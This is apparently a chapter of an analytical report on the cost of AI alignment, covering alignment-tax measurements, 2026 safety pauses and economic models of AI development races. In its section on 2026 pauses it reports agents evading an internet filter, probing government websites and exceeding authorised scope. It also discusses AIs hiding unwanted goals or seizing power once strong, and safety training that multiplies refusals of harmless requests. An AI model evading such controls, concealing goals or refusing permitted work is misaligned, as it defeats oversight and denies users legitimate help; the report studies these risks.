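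### Why a useful AI may still have the wrong goals

An AI with the wrong goals, like the one that wanted high review scores, can still do profitable work and satisfy customers while people can retrain it. The argument that an arbitrarily valued AGI would be useless to its maker therefore shows only that nobody would build one on purpose, and a developer could still build one by mistake.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that alignment research "is simply capabilities research". He compares it to aviation safety, where investigators find out why a plane crashed, fix that fault and move on to the next one. Scott Alexander's reply, *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), imagines Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon becomes a model worker. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and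 give them superhuman strength, confident that beatings will keep working. Decker's good behaviour is real, but it depends on the demons being able to punish him, which they could no longer do under the plan.

An AI might not resemble Decker. Repeated beatings would not make a person stop wanting freedom, but training changes the AI itself and might remove an unwanted goal instead of teaching the AI to hide it. Alexander acknowledges that researchers don't know in detail which of these happens, so his analogy doesn't establish why current models obey. He places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and notes some evidence that bad habits learned on one kind of task don't immediately spread to others.

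Similarly, a system can know about human values without acting on them. A skilled fraudster understands honesty well because he needs to know what will make people trust him. Language models' knowledge of ethics makes it easier to train them to behave ethically, but developers still have to check that the training made the model care about those values, and this may take the longest.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (March 2026) distinguishes making an AI that does roughly what users ask from making one that would remain safe if it became far more powerful than people. Companies have good reasons to work on the first, since it makes money and they can test whether their work succeeded. With a superintelligence, a failed test might leave no second chance.

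One commenter objected that the essay gives no evidence that today's methods would fail on more capable models, and suggested that each new model might hold its principles more deeply than the last. Another asked for evidence that the methods would succeed. Both are fair points, but neither side yet has results from an AI that could take over. A careful developer would have to spend time looking for such evidence, while a less careful one could proceed without it.

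Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. The failures so far have been easy to find, because bad intentions often appeared in the models' written output and people could understand what the models were doing. He expects harder problems when people can no longer judge an AI's work, and when companies train AIs on long tasks, such as running a business, that reward gathering money and influence. He thinks the evidence does not rule out that alignment is as difficult as the Apollo programme, rather than the steam engine. If he is right, developers have mostly done the easier part of alignment so far.

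### Choosing the project to compare with

People who think alignment slows a project down and people who think it gives the project an advantage are often comparing a careful project with different rivals. A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* explains that both can be right, because alignment work might make AI more useful on average even though the nearest aligned AGI is further away than the nearest dangerous one. Suppose a developer needs ten safety methods. Nine improve the product, so every company uses them. The tenth takes six months and makes no difference that customers notice. A company that uses all ten gets a better product from the first nine, but it finishes six months later than rivals that skip the tenth.

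The rival project in Yudkowsky's comparison ignores its AGI's goals entirely. If that project takes 24 months, his proposition implies that a careful one will take at least 36. A commercial rival would do the alignment work that its customers notice, so it would spend some of those 12 extra months too. The table assumes that the careful project takes exactly 36 months, and its shares are illustrative because nobody knows the real share.

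| Share of the extra 12 months that customers would demand anyway | Rival finishes | Careful project finishes | Delay compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the rival ignores goals) | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| 25% | Month 27 | Month 36 | 9 months |
| 50% | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| 75% | Month 33 | Month 36 | 3 months |
| All | Month 36 | Month 36 | None |

The last row applies if a system that satisfies its customers is also safe when it can take over, because the careful project would then have no extra work to do. The first row describes a rival with no customers to please and no interest in controlling its AGI. Such a rival is hard to find among today's leading companies.

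The rows between them seem more realistic, but a company might not stay in the same row. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to fix faults that people can easily notice and measure, but is more doubtful that it will fix the rest. As AI takes on work that fewer people can check, customers may notice a smaller share of its faults. A company might also keep its most capable AI for its own research. Its engineers would then be the only customers, and they would complain about broken code much sooner than about a hidden goal.

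Even the three-month delay is longer than the typical recent lead on Epoch AI's index.

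## Measuring what safety has cost so far

Nobody has aligned an AGI, so nobody knows how long it takes. But researchers can measure how much worse existing models become at ordinary tasks after safety training, a loss they call the alignment tax. Most measurements come from open-weight models far smaller than the leading ones, because outsiders can train those. The time that safety work takes is harder to measure, but pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea.

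### How to calculate the tax

Researchers test a model on general tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or following detailed instructions. They then train it to be safer and test it again:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A model that scores 70 before safety training and 67 after has a tax of three points. If it scores 72 after, the tax is minus two, because the training made it more capable as well as safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this tax as Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe), where θ is the billions of numbers a model learns in training and Φ is its score on the general tests.

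The formula doesn't measure how safe the model became. A developer who does no safety training has a tax of zero, so a low tax is good news only if the training worked.

### The first measurements

Early results suggested that large models might lose little or no capability when aligned. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues gave models a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This improved the models' conduct without making the large ones less capable. A year later, Bai and colleagues trained models on human feedback and found that small ones lost ability on many tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters often improved.

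OpenAI found an alignment tax when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022. The new model scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on several of these tests.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced this kind of forgetting by averaging the model's learned numbers from before and after training. For example, a number that had changed from 0.2 to 0.6 became 0.4. The averaged model kept more of its old abilities but less of what it had just learned.

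### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models raised the question again, because their written reasoning gives them more chances to produce harmful content. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

*Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) measured how safety training changed reasoning models' scores on tests of advanced mathematics and science. One of the models, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to about 60% of harmful requests before the training. Training it on examples with long reasoning about the request cut that to about 31% and lowered its average test score by about seven points. Training it instead on examples with one short thought followed by a refusal cut harmful answers to below 1% but lowered the average score by about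 31 points.

A loss of 31 points would make the model useless for much of its intended work. But the size of the loss depended heavily on the examples, and the short refusals may have taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. The experiment therefore measures the loss from two particular methods, and doesn't establish that a reasoning model must lose this much to become safe.

### Reducing the tax step by step

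Safety training changes a model's learned numbers a little at a time. At each step, a computer works out which small change would most improve the model's answers to a batch of safety examples. The same numbers also support the model's other abilities, so this change may make it worse at something else. Sun and colleagues try to remove the part of each change that interferes:

1. They choose the abilities they want to protect, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and collect 100 to 200 examples of each.
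2. For each ability, they calculate the direction of change to which it is most sensitive.
3. They calculate the direction that would most improve safety.
4. They subtract any part of the safety direction that lies along a protected direction.
5. They change the model in the direction that remains and repeat the process. Every few steps, they recalculate the protected directions, which shift as the model changes.

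The fourth step computes g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg), where g is the safety direction and the columns of U are the protected directions, adjusted to be perpendicular to each other and have length one.

Suppose a model had only two learned numbers, and its general ability depended only on the first. Safety training would change the numbers by 3 and 4. The method removes the change to the first number, so general ability stays the same. The remaining step improves safety 64% as much as the full one, because the improvement is proportional to 3² + 4² = 25 for the full step and 4² = 16 for the remaining one. This calculation is reliable only for small steps, so a real model can still lose some ability.

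Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 10,000 safety examples. They also tried averaging the old and new models, as Lin and colleagues had done, and mixing in general training data. Averaging their published scores on four safety tests and six general ones gives these results:

| Training | Safety score | General score | Tax |
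|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | None |
| Ordinary safety training | 85.4 | 53.7 | 3.3 |
| Averaged with the original model | 73.6 | 55.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixed with general data | 68.4 | 52.0 | 4.9 |
| With the protected directions | 83.1 | 55.7 | 1.2 |

Protecting general abilities reduced the tax by more than half and lowered safety by only 2.3 points. Averaging the models reduced the tax almost as much but lowered safety by nearly 12 points. Anyone who compared only the last column would miss this difference. The "average gain" that Sun and colleagues report as their main result has a related weakness. It combines improvements in safety with changes in ability, so it can rise even when the tax is substantial.

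The protected version of safety training also took about 61% longer than the ordinary version (2 hours 56 minutes, up from 1 hour 49 minutes). An extra hour hardly matters in a project that lasts months, but it is an example of a developer accepting longer training so that alignment reduces performance less.

The method protects only the abilities that the developer thought to include. In a separate experiment with a different form of safety training, the model's score on short factual questions fell from 3.33 to 1.57. Protecting truthfulness raised it to 3.17, but protecting only helpfulness raised it to 1.94. The protection also failed when the researchers never recalculated the directions.

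### A tax worked out by hand

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built models with a setting, λ, that strengthens or weakens the effect of their alignment training. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before this training, at λ = 1 the training has its normal effect, and at λ = 2 the effect is roughly doubled. The training favours helpful, honest and harmless answers, so any loss in performance comes from alignment in this broad sense, not from safety training alone.

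They tested two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score fell from 82.22 to 72.71, so the tax was:

82.22 − 72.71 = 9.51 points

The same subtraction gives the other results:

| Model and test | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Tax at λ = 1 | Tax at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 82.22 | 72.71 | 9.51 | 16.72 |
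| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 71.39 | 70.37 | 1.02 | 2.08 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 57.01 | 60.65 | −3.64 | 2.27 |
| Llama3.1-8B, general knowledge | 59.78 | 59.91 | −0.13 | −0.23 |

At normal strength, the average tax across the four rows is about 1.7 points. That average is misleading for anyone using Qwen for mathematics, because its wrong answers rose from about 18 in every 100 to about 27. Llama improved at mathematics with the same kind of training, so alignment does not inevitably cause this loss.

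Llama's improvement also disappeared when the training became stronger, with its mathematics score going from 3.64 points above the original at normal strength to 2.27 points below it at double strength. A little alignment can therefore preserve or even improve performance when a lot of it would reduce performance. AGI developers who measure the effect of today's alignment on performance cannot assume that a much stricter standard would have the same effect.

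Some of the tax came from a gap in the training data. At double strength, Qwen's score on the second question in a conversation fell from 7.01 to 5.58 out of ten. Zhu and colleagues suspected this was because the alignment examples contained only one question each. When they gave a model extra practice with longer conversations before the alignment training, its score fell only from 7.20 to 7.06.

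### Small averages and uneven losses

Developers usually add most safety training near the end, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started much earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text. For one model, they added invented documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

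The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions about scenarios the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The average score on seven tests of ability fell by at most four points. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last 10% of this early training, so a developer could add them to an existing model without starting again. This is a large improvement for a small loss of ability, though a model that picks the aligned answer to a multiple-choice question may act differently when it has a real task.

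*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reasoning model separate rewards for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, acting consistently with its reasoning and offering useful advice. It combines these rewards with a version of the projection method that changes the safety direction only when it conflicts with reasoning. The paper counts only losses as a tax, so an improvement is recorded as a tax of zero.

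This training raised the average safety score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 44.03 to 92.80 and lowered its average general score from 65.50 to 64.82. A model twice as large improved slightly on the general tests. The paper claims that the method effectively eliminates the tax, and these averages come close to supporting that.

The smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. These percentages fit a test of 166 problems, which would mean the model solved 56 instead of 66. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a margin of error on the difference of about plus or minus ten points, so the six-point fall could be due to chance. A small average tax could also be due to chance, and researchers often don't check. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about tests like LiveCodeBench, only 16% of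 which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

A clearer drawback appeared outside the general tests. The smaller model originally refused 4.67% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. After safety training it refused 22.33%, even though the researchers had also trained it specifically to avoid this mistake. With safety training alone, it refused 47.67%. The problem could not show up in its mathematics score, because mathematics questions rarely look dangerous.

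### When a model knows the answer but refuses

A model that refuses a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models what people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa think, and compared the answers with surveys. On sensitive subjects such as religious tolerance and gender equality, the refusal rate of the model OLMo-32B rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then to 35.7% over three stages of training. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then barely changed, at 0.667, on a scale where 1 is an exact match with the survey average.

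Zahraei and colleagues also found that when models refused to answer, the probabilities they assigned to possible answers were, on average, slightly closer to the surveys than the answers they gave freely. By adjusting the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusal, the researchers could move its refusal rate from 0% to 100%. This suggests that training mostly taught the models to withhold answers and did not erase what they knew.

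A user still loses something when a model refuses. If each refusal counts as an accuracy of zero, OLMo-32B's overall score at the three stages is:

- 0.907 × 0.599 ≈ 0.54
- 0.814 × 0.670 ≈ 0.55
- 0.643 × 0.667 ≈ 0.43

By this measure, the second stage did not reduce the model's usefulness, but the third reduced it by about a fifth. Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean extra refusals on sensitive questions, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean lost reasoning ability. The same model can therefore have a high safety tax under one definition and none under the other.

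The loss of helpfulness from safety training also varies by language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four models with versions that had largely lost the tendency to refuse. They asked harmless questions that looked dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had another AI choose the more helpful answer. In most of the models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Much of the loss came from answers with fewer practical details, which counting refusals would not measure.

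One model, Qwen3-32B, showed the opposite pattern. The judge preferred the version without safety training in 57.4% of English comparisons, but in only 47.9% on average across four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that often failed to take effect outside English, so users of those languages lost less usefulness but also received less protection.

### Time lost in 2026

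Two leading companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons in the summer and autumn of 2026. This is better evidence of delay than test scores, which cannot measure how long a developer had to wait.

OpenAI's first pauses followed the Hugging Face incident. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company had paused internal work on its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

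A broader pause followed later that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

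On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations involving outside systems, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and reassigned engineers. Reassigning engineers slows their previous work.

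These delays are large enough to matter in a close race, since two weeks is more than a quarter of the seven-week median lead on Epoch AI's index. But a two-week pause in one kind of training doesn't necessarily delay the next model by two weeks, because researchers can do other work in the meantime. The shelved release, like other limits on use, delays AGI only if it slows the company's own research.

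Some of this time went on security and some on alignment. A better internet filter restrains an agent whatever its goals are. A developer with no interest in alignment would still want to stop rivals from stealing its model, so time spent preventing theft does not count as time spent on alignment. The time spent on GPT-6.1 Astra more clearly does, because the fault was in how the model behaved, and a filter could only have limited the consequences. The earlier pauses are harder to classify because OpenAI had to find out both how its agents had got past their restrictions and why they had tried, and outsiders cannot tell how much time each question took.

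### What the figures leave out

All these figures come from systems that cannot take over the world. The test scores show how much performance a model loses when it is taught to refuse harmful requests or choose better actions in a written scenario. A developer might accept that loss and still have an AGI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, warn more generally that safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain.

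The figures also can't confirm or refute the 2017 proposition that alignment adds at least 50% or two years to a project. A direct test would have to compare two projects that both reached AGI, only one of which had aligned it. A loss of 1.2 points on a general test is little help in estimating the delay, because nobody knows how many weeks of further development would recover those points. It may take very few, since general progress could make up the loss without any change to the safety method.

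The tax also excludes the work of inventing a method, including failed attempts, because it only compares a model before and after the method is applied. Each of Tice and colleagues' main training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip. Four such runs would occupy 1,000 chips for a little over three days, which a large company could easily afford. But a method for aligning a superintelligence might need years of research before anyone could start such a run, and the model's test scores would not reflect any of that time.

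The pauses come closer to measuring the delay that matters in a race, but they too measure only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work after failures that people had noticed and survived. A developer approaching a critical try would have to spend time looking for failures that had not happened yet, with no incident to help it judge when it had looked long enough.

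## How a race turns the cost of safety into less safety

A developer that pauses for two weeks of safety work loses its place in the race only if a rival keeps working, so each developer has to guess what the others will do. Premise 5 is that developers compete to be first, and several formal models estimate how much safety they give up as a result. The models differ on whether more competitors and greater openness add to the danger, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a developer can see and how it can respond.

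### The 2013 model

Most later work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built at Oxford and published in a journal in 2016. It has n teams, and two numbers describe each of them:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

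A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster, as a government might if it expected its enemy to use a superintelligence to rule the world.

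Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much teams differ in capability compared with that loss. If μ is 1.5, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by one and a half times the loss from complete safety. When μ is large, the loss is small compared with the typical lead.

### A race between two teams

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and neither knows how capable either of them is. They have the same information, so they choose the same level of safety. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

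1. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains ε × se/μ.
2. It had a 1/n chance of finishing first anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, because neither can then do better by changing its own choice alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Here it means:

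se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In this race it gives 1.5/2 = 0.75, so there is a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams chose complete safety, each one's expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. But if either team chose it, the other could gain by cutting a few precautions.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the same kind of calculation gives s = x/(en − e + 1), which is half the team's capability in this race. A weak team takes more risks because it will probably lose otherwise.

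If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one can work out how much safety it can keep and still win. If the leader's safety is s and its lead in capability is Δ, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ to catch up, and its payoff would then be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), so it has no reason to catch up as long as s is no higher than Δ/e.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If they know neither number, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If both know both numbers, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 because it is only 0.3 ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If its rival's capability were only 0.2, the leader could be completely safe.

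### Enmity, more teams and more information

That example is one close race. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. With μ = 1.5, the results are:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
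| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, because a team has less to gain by overtaking its rival.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has a one-in-five chance of winning against four rivals, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions than it would be with fewer rivals. But cutting precautions still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

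The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. Extra players also reduce recklessness in the model from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), where everyone pursues an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Most of the danger in that model comes from adding a second competitor.

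The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. At an enmity of 1, learning about rivals adds a little more danger, because even a strong team takes risks if it finds a rival close behind. At an enmity of 0.5, the same information slightly reduces the danger, from 33% to 30%.

This only weakly supports secrecy between real developers, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and cannot slow down after seeing a rival do so. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

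### Gan's model of a race over time

The economist Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is the newest attempt to quantify the race. In its model, takeoff begins when an AI can do all machine learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Safety work takes time to produce results, so a developer that moves faster reaches each level of capability knowing less about safety.

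The danger at any moment is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

- F is the AI's capability, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising.
- h(F) is the hazard of having an AI of that capability in use. It continues even if development stops.
- k(F) × Ḟ is the hazard of training stronger AIs whose properties nobody knows yet. It doubles if development goes twice as fast.
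- S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to it, which cuts both kinds of hazard by 64%.

Slowing down therefore gives safety research more time but exposes the world to each level of AI for longer. If the total hazard over the takeoff is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize. If developer n finishes in month T_n, its chance of winning is:

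p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers)

Gan sets κ, which measures how much an early finish matters, at 0.075 per month. A developer that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together then has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three finish at the same time. It could still lose if customers prefer a later product.

### Why each developer goes too fast

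A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stood to gain, but a developer deciding whether to speed up considers only its own loss.

Suppose that if all N developers delayed by a month, the total hazard would fall by V. If only one delays, the total falls by V/N. That developer also gets its rewards a month later, which costs it r, and has a worse chance of the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Delay is worthwhile for it only if the benefit is at least as large as these costs, and multiplying both sides by N gives:

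V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule delays every developer equally, so it doesn't change their chances of winning the prize. Under such a rule, they would all gain from any month of delay that reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 points. A racing developer therefore rejects many delays that would benefit all three.

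| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that a developer's total computing power doubles every six months, which would make it about 2,900 times as large after 69 months. A developer that used only 0.06% of its computing power on capability would finish only because of this growth.

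Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point gap between the race and the common rule. But this share depends on the order of removal. If developers first count the full harm of their own speed, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a developer that ignores two thirds of the damage will take much larger risks for the same prize.

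More competitors also make this race faster. Two developers take about 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four spend as much on capability as they can and face an 81% chance. If every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the risk in a race falls only from 75% to about 54%, because developers also shift computing power from customers to capability. Under a common rule with the same requirement, the risk would be 4.1%.

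### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and used them as inputs to his model. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the value of κ that produces this result. The model's outputs, 69 months and 6%, depend on these choices. None of these numbers is an estimate of what real companies will do.

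A lower starting risk changes both the size of the problem and its main cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest for the prize then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, less than the harm that developers impose on each other.

Gan counts hazard only during the takeoff. He assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. His totals therefore leave out the risk that a misaligned AI waits until after the takeoff to seize power. He also leaves out foreign rivals, who might overtake developers bound by a 69-month rule.

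The model can't fit some reasonable inputs. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on spending half their computing power on capability. The same 75% risk is then spread over fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, and developers gain more by hurrying through it. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 12 or nine months, the developers race as hard as they can.

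The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because delay then helps so little that developers would spend more than half on capability even without a contest. It fails too if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49% (Gan assumes 40%), or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from using AI rather than training stronger systems.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

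Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout the takeoff. Two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time might be more cautious, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

In the model, safety improves steadily by itself, at a fraction g of a racing firm's speed. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI is ahead of safety. Once one is, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

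Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 − 10 = 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%, so racing together adds five points. But a firm that slows down while its rival races loses ten points of growth, half of its own 20%. If the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are, two firms that start level with safety have three possible situations:

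- Below a hazard of 5% a year, they cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5% and 10%, they might both race or both keep to the safe pace.
- Above 10%, the safe pace can last, and permanent racing cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

In symbols, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Between them, both firms would be better off if both went at the safe pace, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm that slows down by itself may lose its lead to a rival that keeps racing.

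Greater danger can therefore make a race less likely, as long as the firms recognise it. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, but the requirement is demanding, because the firms have to agree roughly on how dangerous their AI is and where safe development ends. Even then, they may race if they start too far ahead of safety, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to keep. Suppose a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, six months after building it. With g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. In the middle range of hazards, the safe pace lasts only if this delay is short enough. The 2013 model suggests the opposite, that information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because each team chooses only once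 and can use knowledge of a close rival only to take more risks. A firm that can change speed can also use that knowledge to reward its rival's restraint.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing AI rather than using it. A firm that stops developing stops adding to future risk but keeps the profits from what it has already built. The paper's argument for restraint depends on firms seeing immediately when a rival stops, and on each trusting the other to act rationally.

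*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that danger does not deter a race when a catastrophe would harm every player. If a firm expects the same loss whether it or its rival deploys first, the loss cannot affect its decision about when to deploy. The paper's disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about whether one firm's restraint reduces the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it does, because only the firm in front determines the danger. That roughly describes a leader with a clear advantage, but a company level with four others may reasonably think that the risk will be the same whatever it does.

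### Racing for something not worth having

That reasoning can keep a firm in a race it wishes nobody had started. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As an industry splits into more firms, it puts more of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it.

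Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, and a catastrophe costs every firm 30. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, building AGI is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 to the winner, so a firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if four rivals are going to try anyway, staying out is worth −9, because the firm still suffers any catastrophe. If joining doesn't change the risk and gives the firm a one-in-five chance of winning, joining is worth −9 + 1.4 = −7.6, so the firm does better by joining. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. The article suggests that this may be why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in AI.

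Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but doesn't always make it more dangerous. The extra resources reduce the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend enough of them on safety, and increase it when the number is above. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new developer brings its own computing power, and the rules fix its spending on safety. In both models, a race between more developers is still more dangerous, at least with the numbers Gan tries.

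### An experiment with paired participants

The models assume that developers calculate well. To see how people actually behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched people online in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The participant also earned points in each round:

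| Participant's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tied pair split them. But a participant who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

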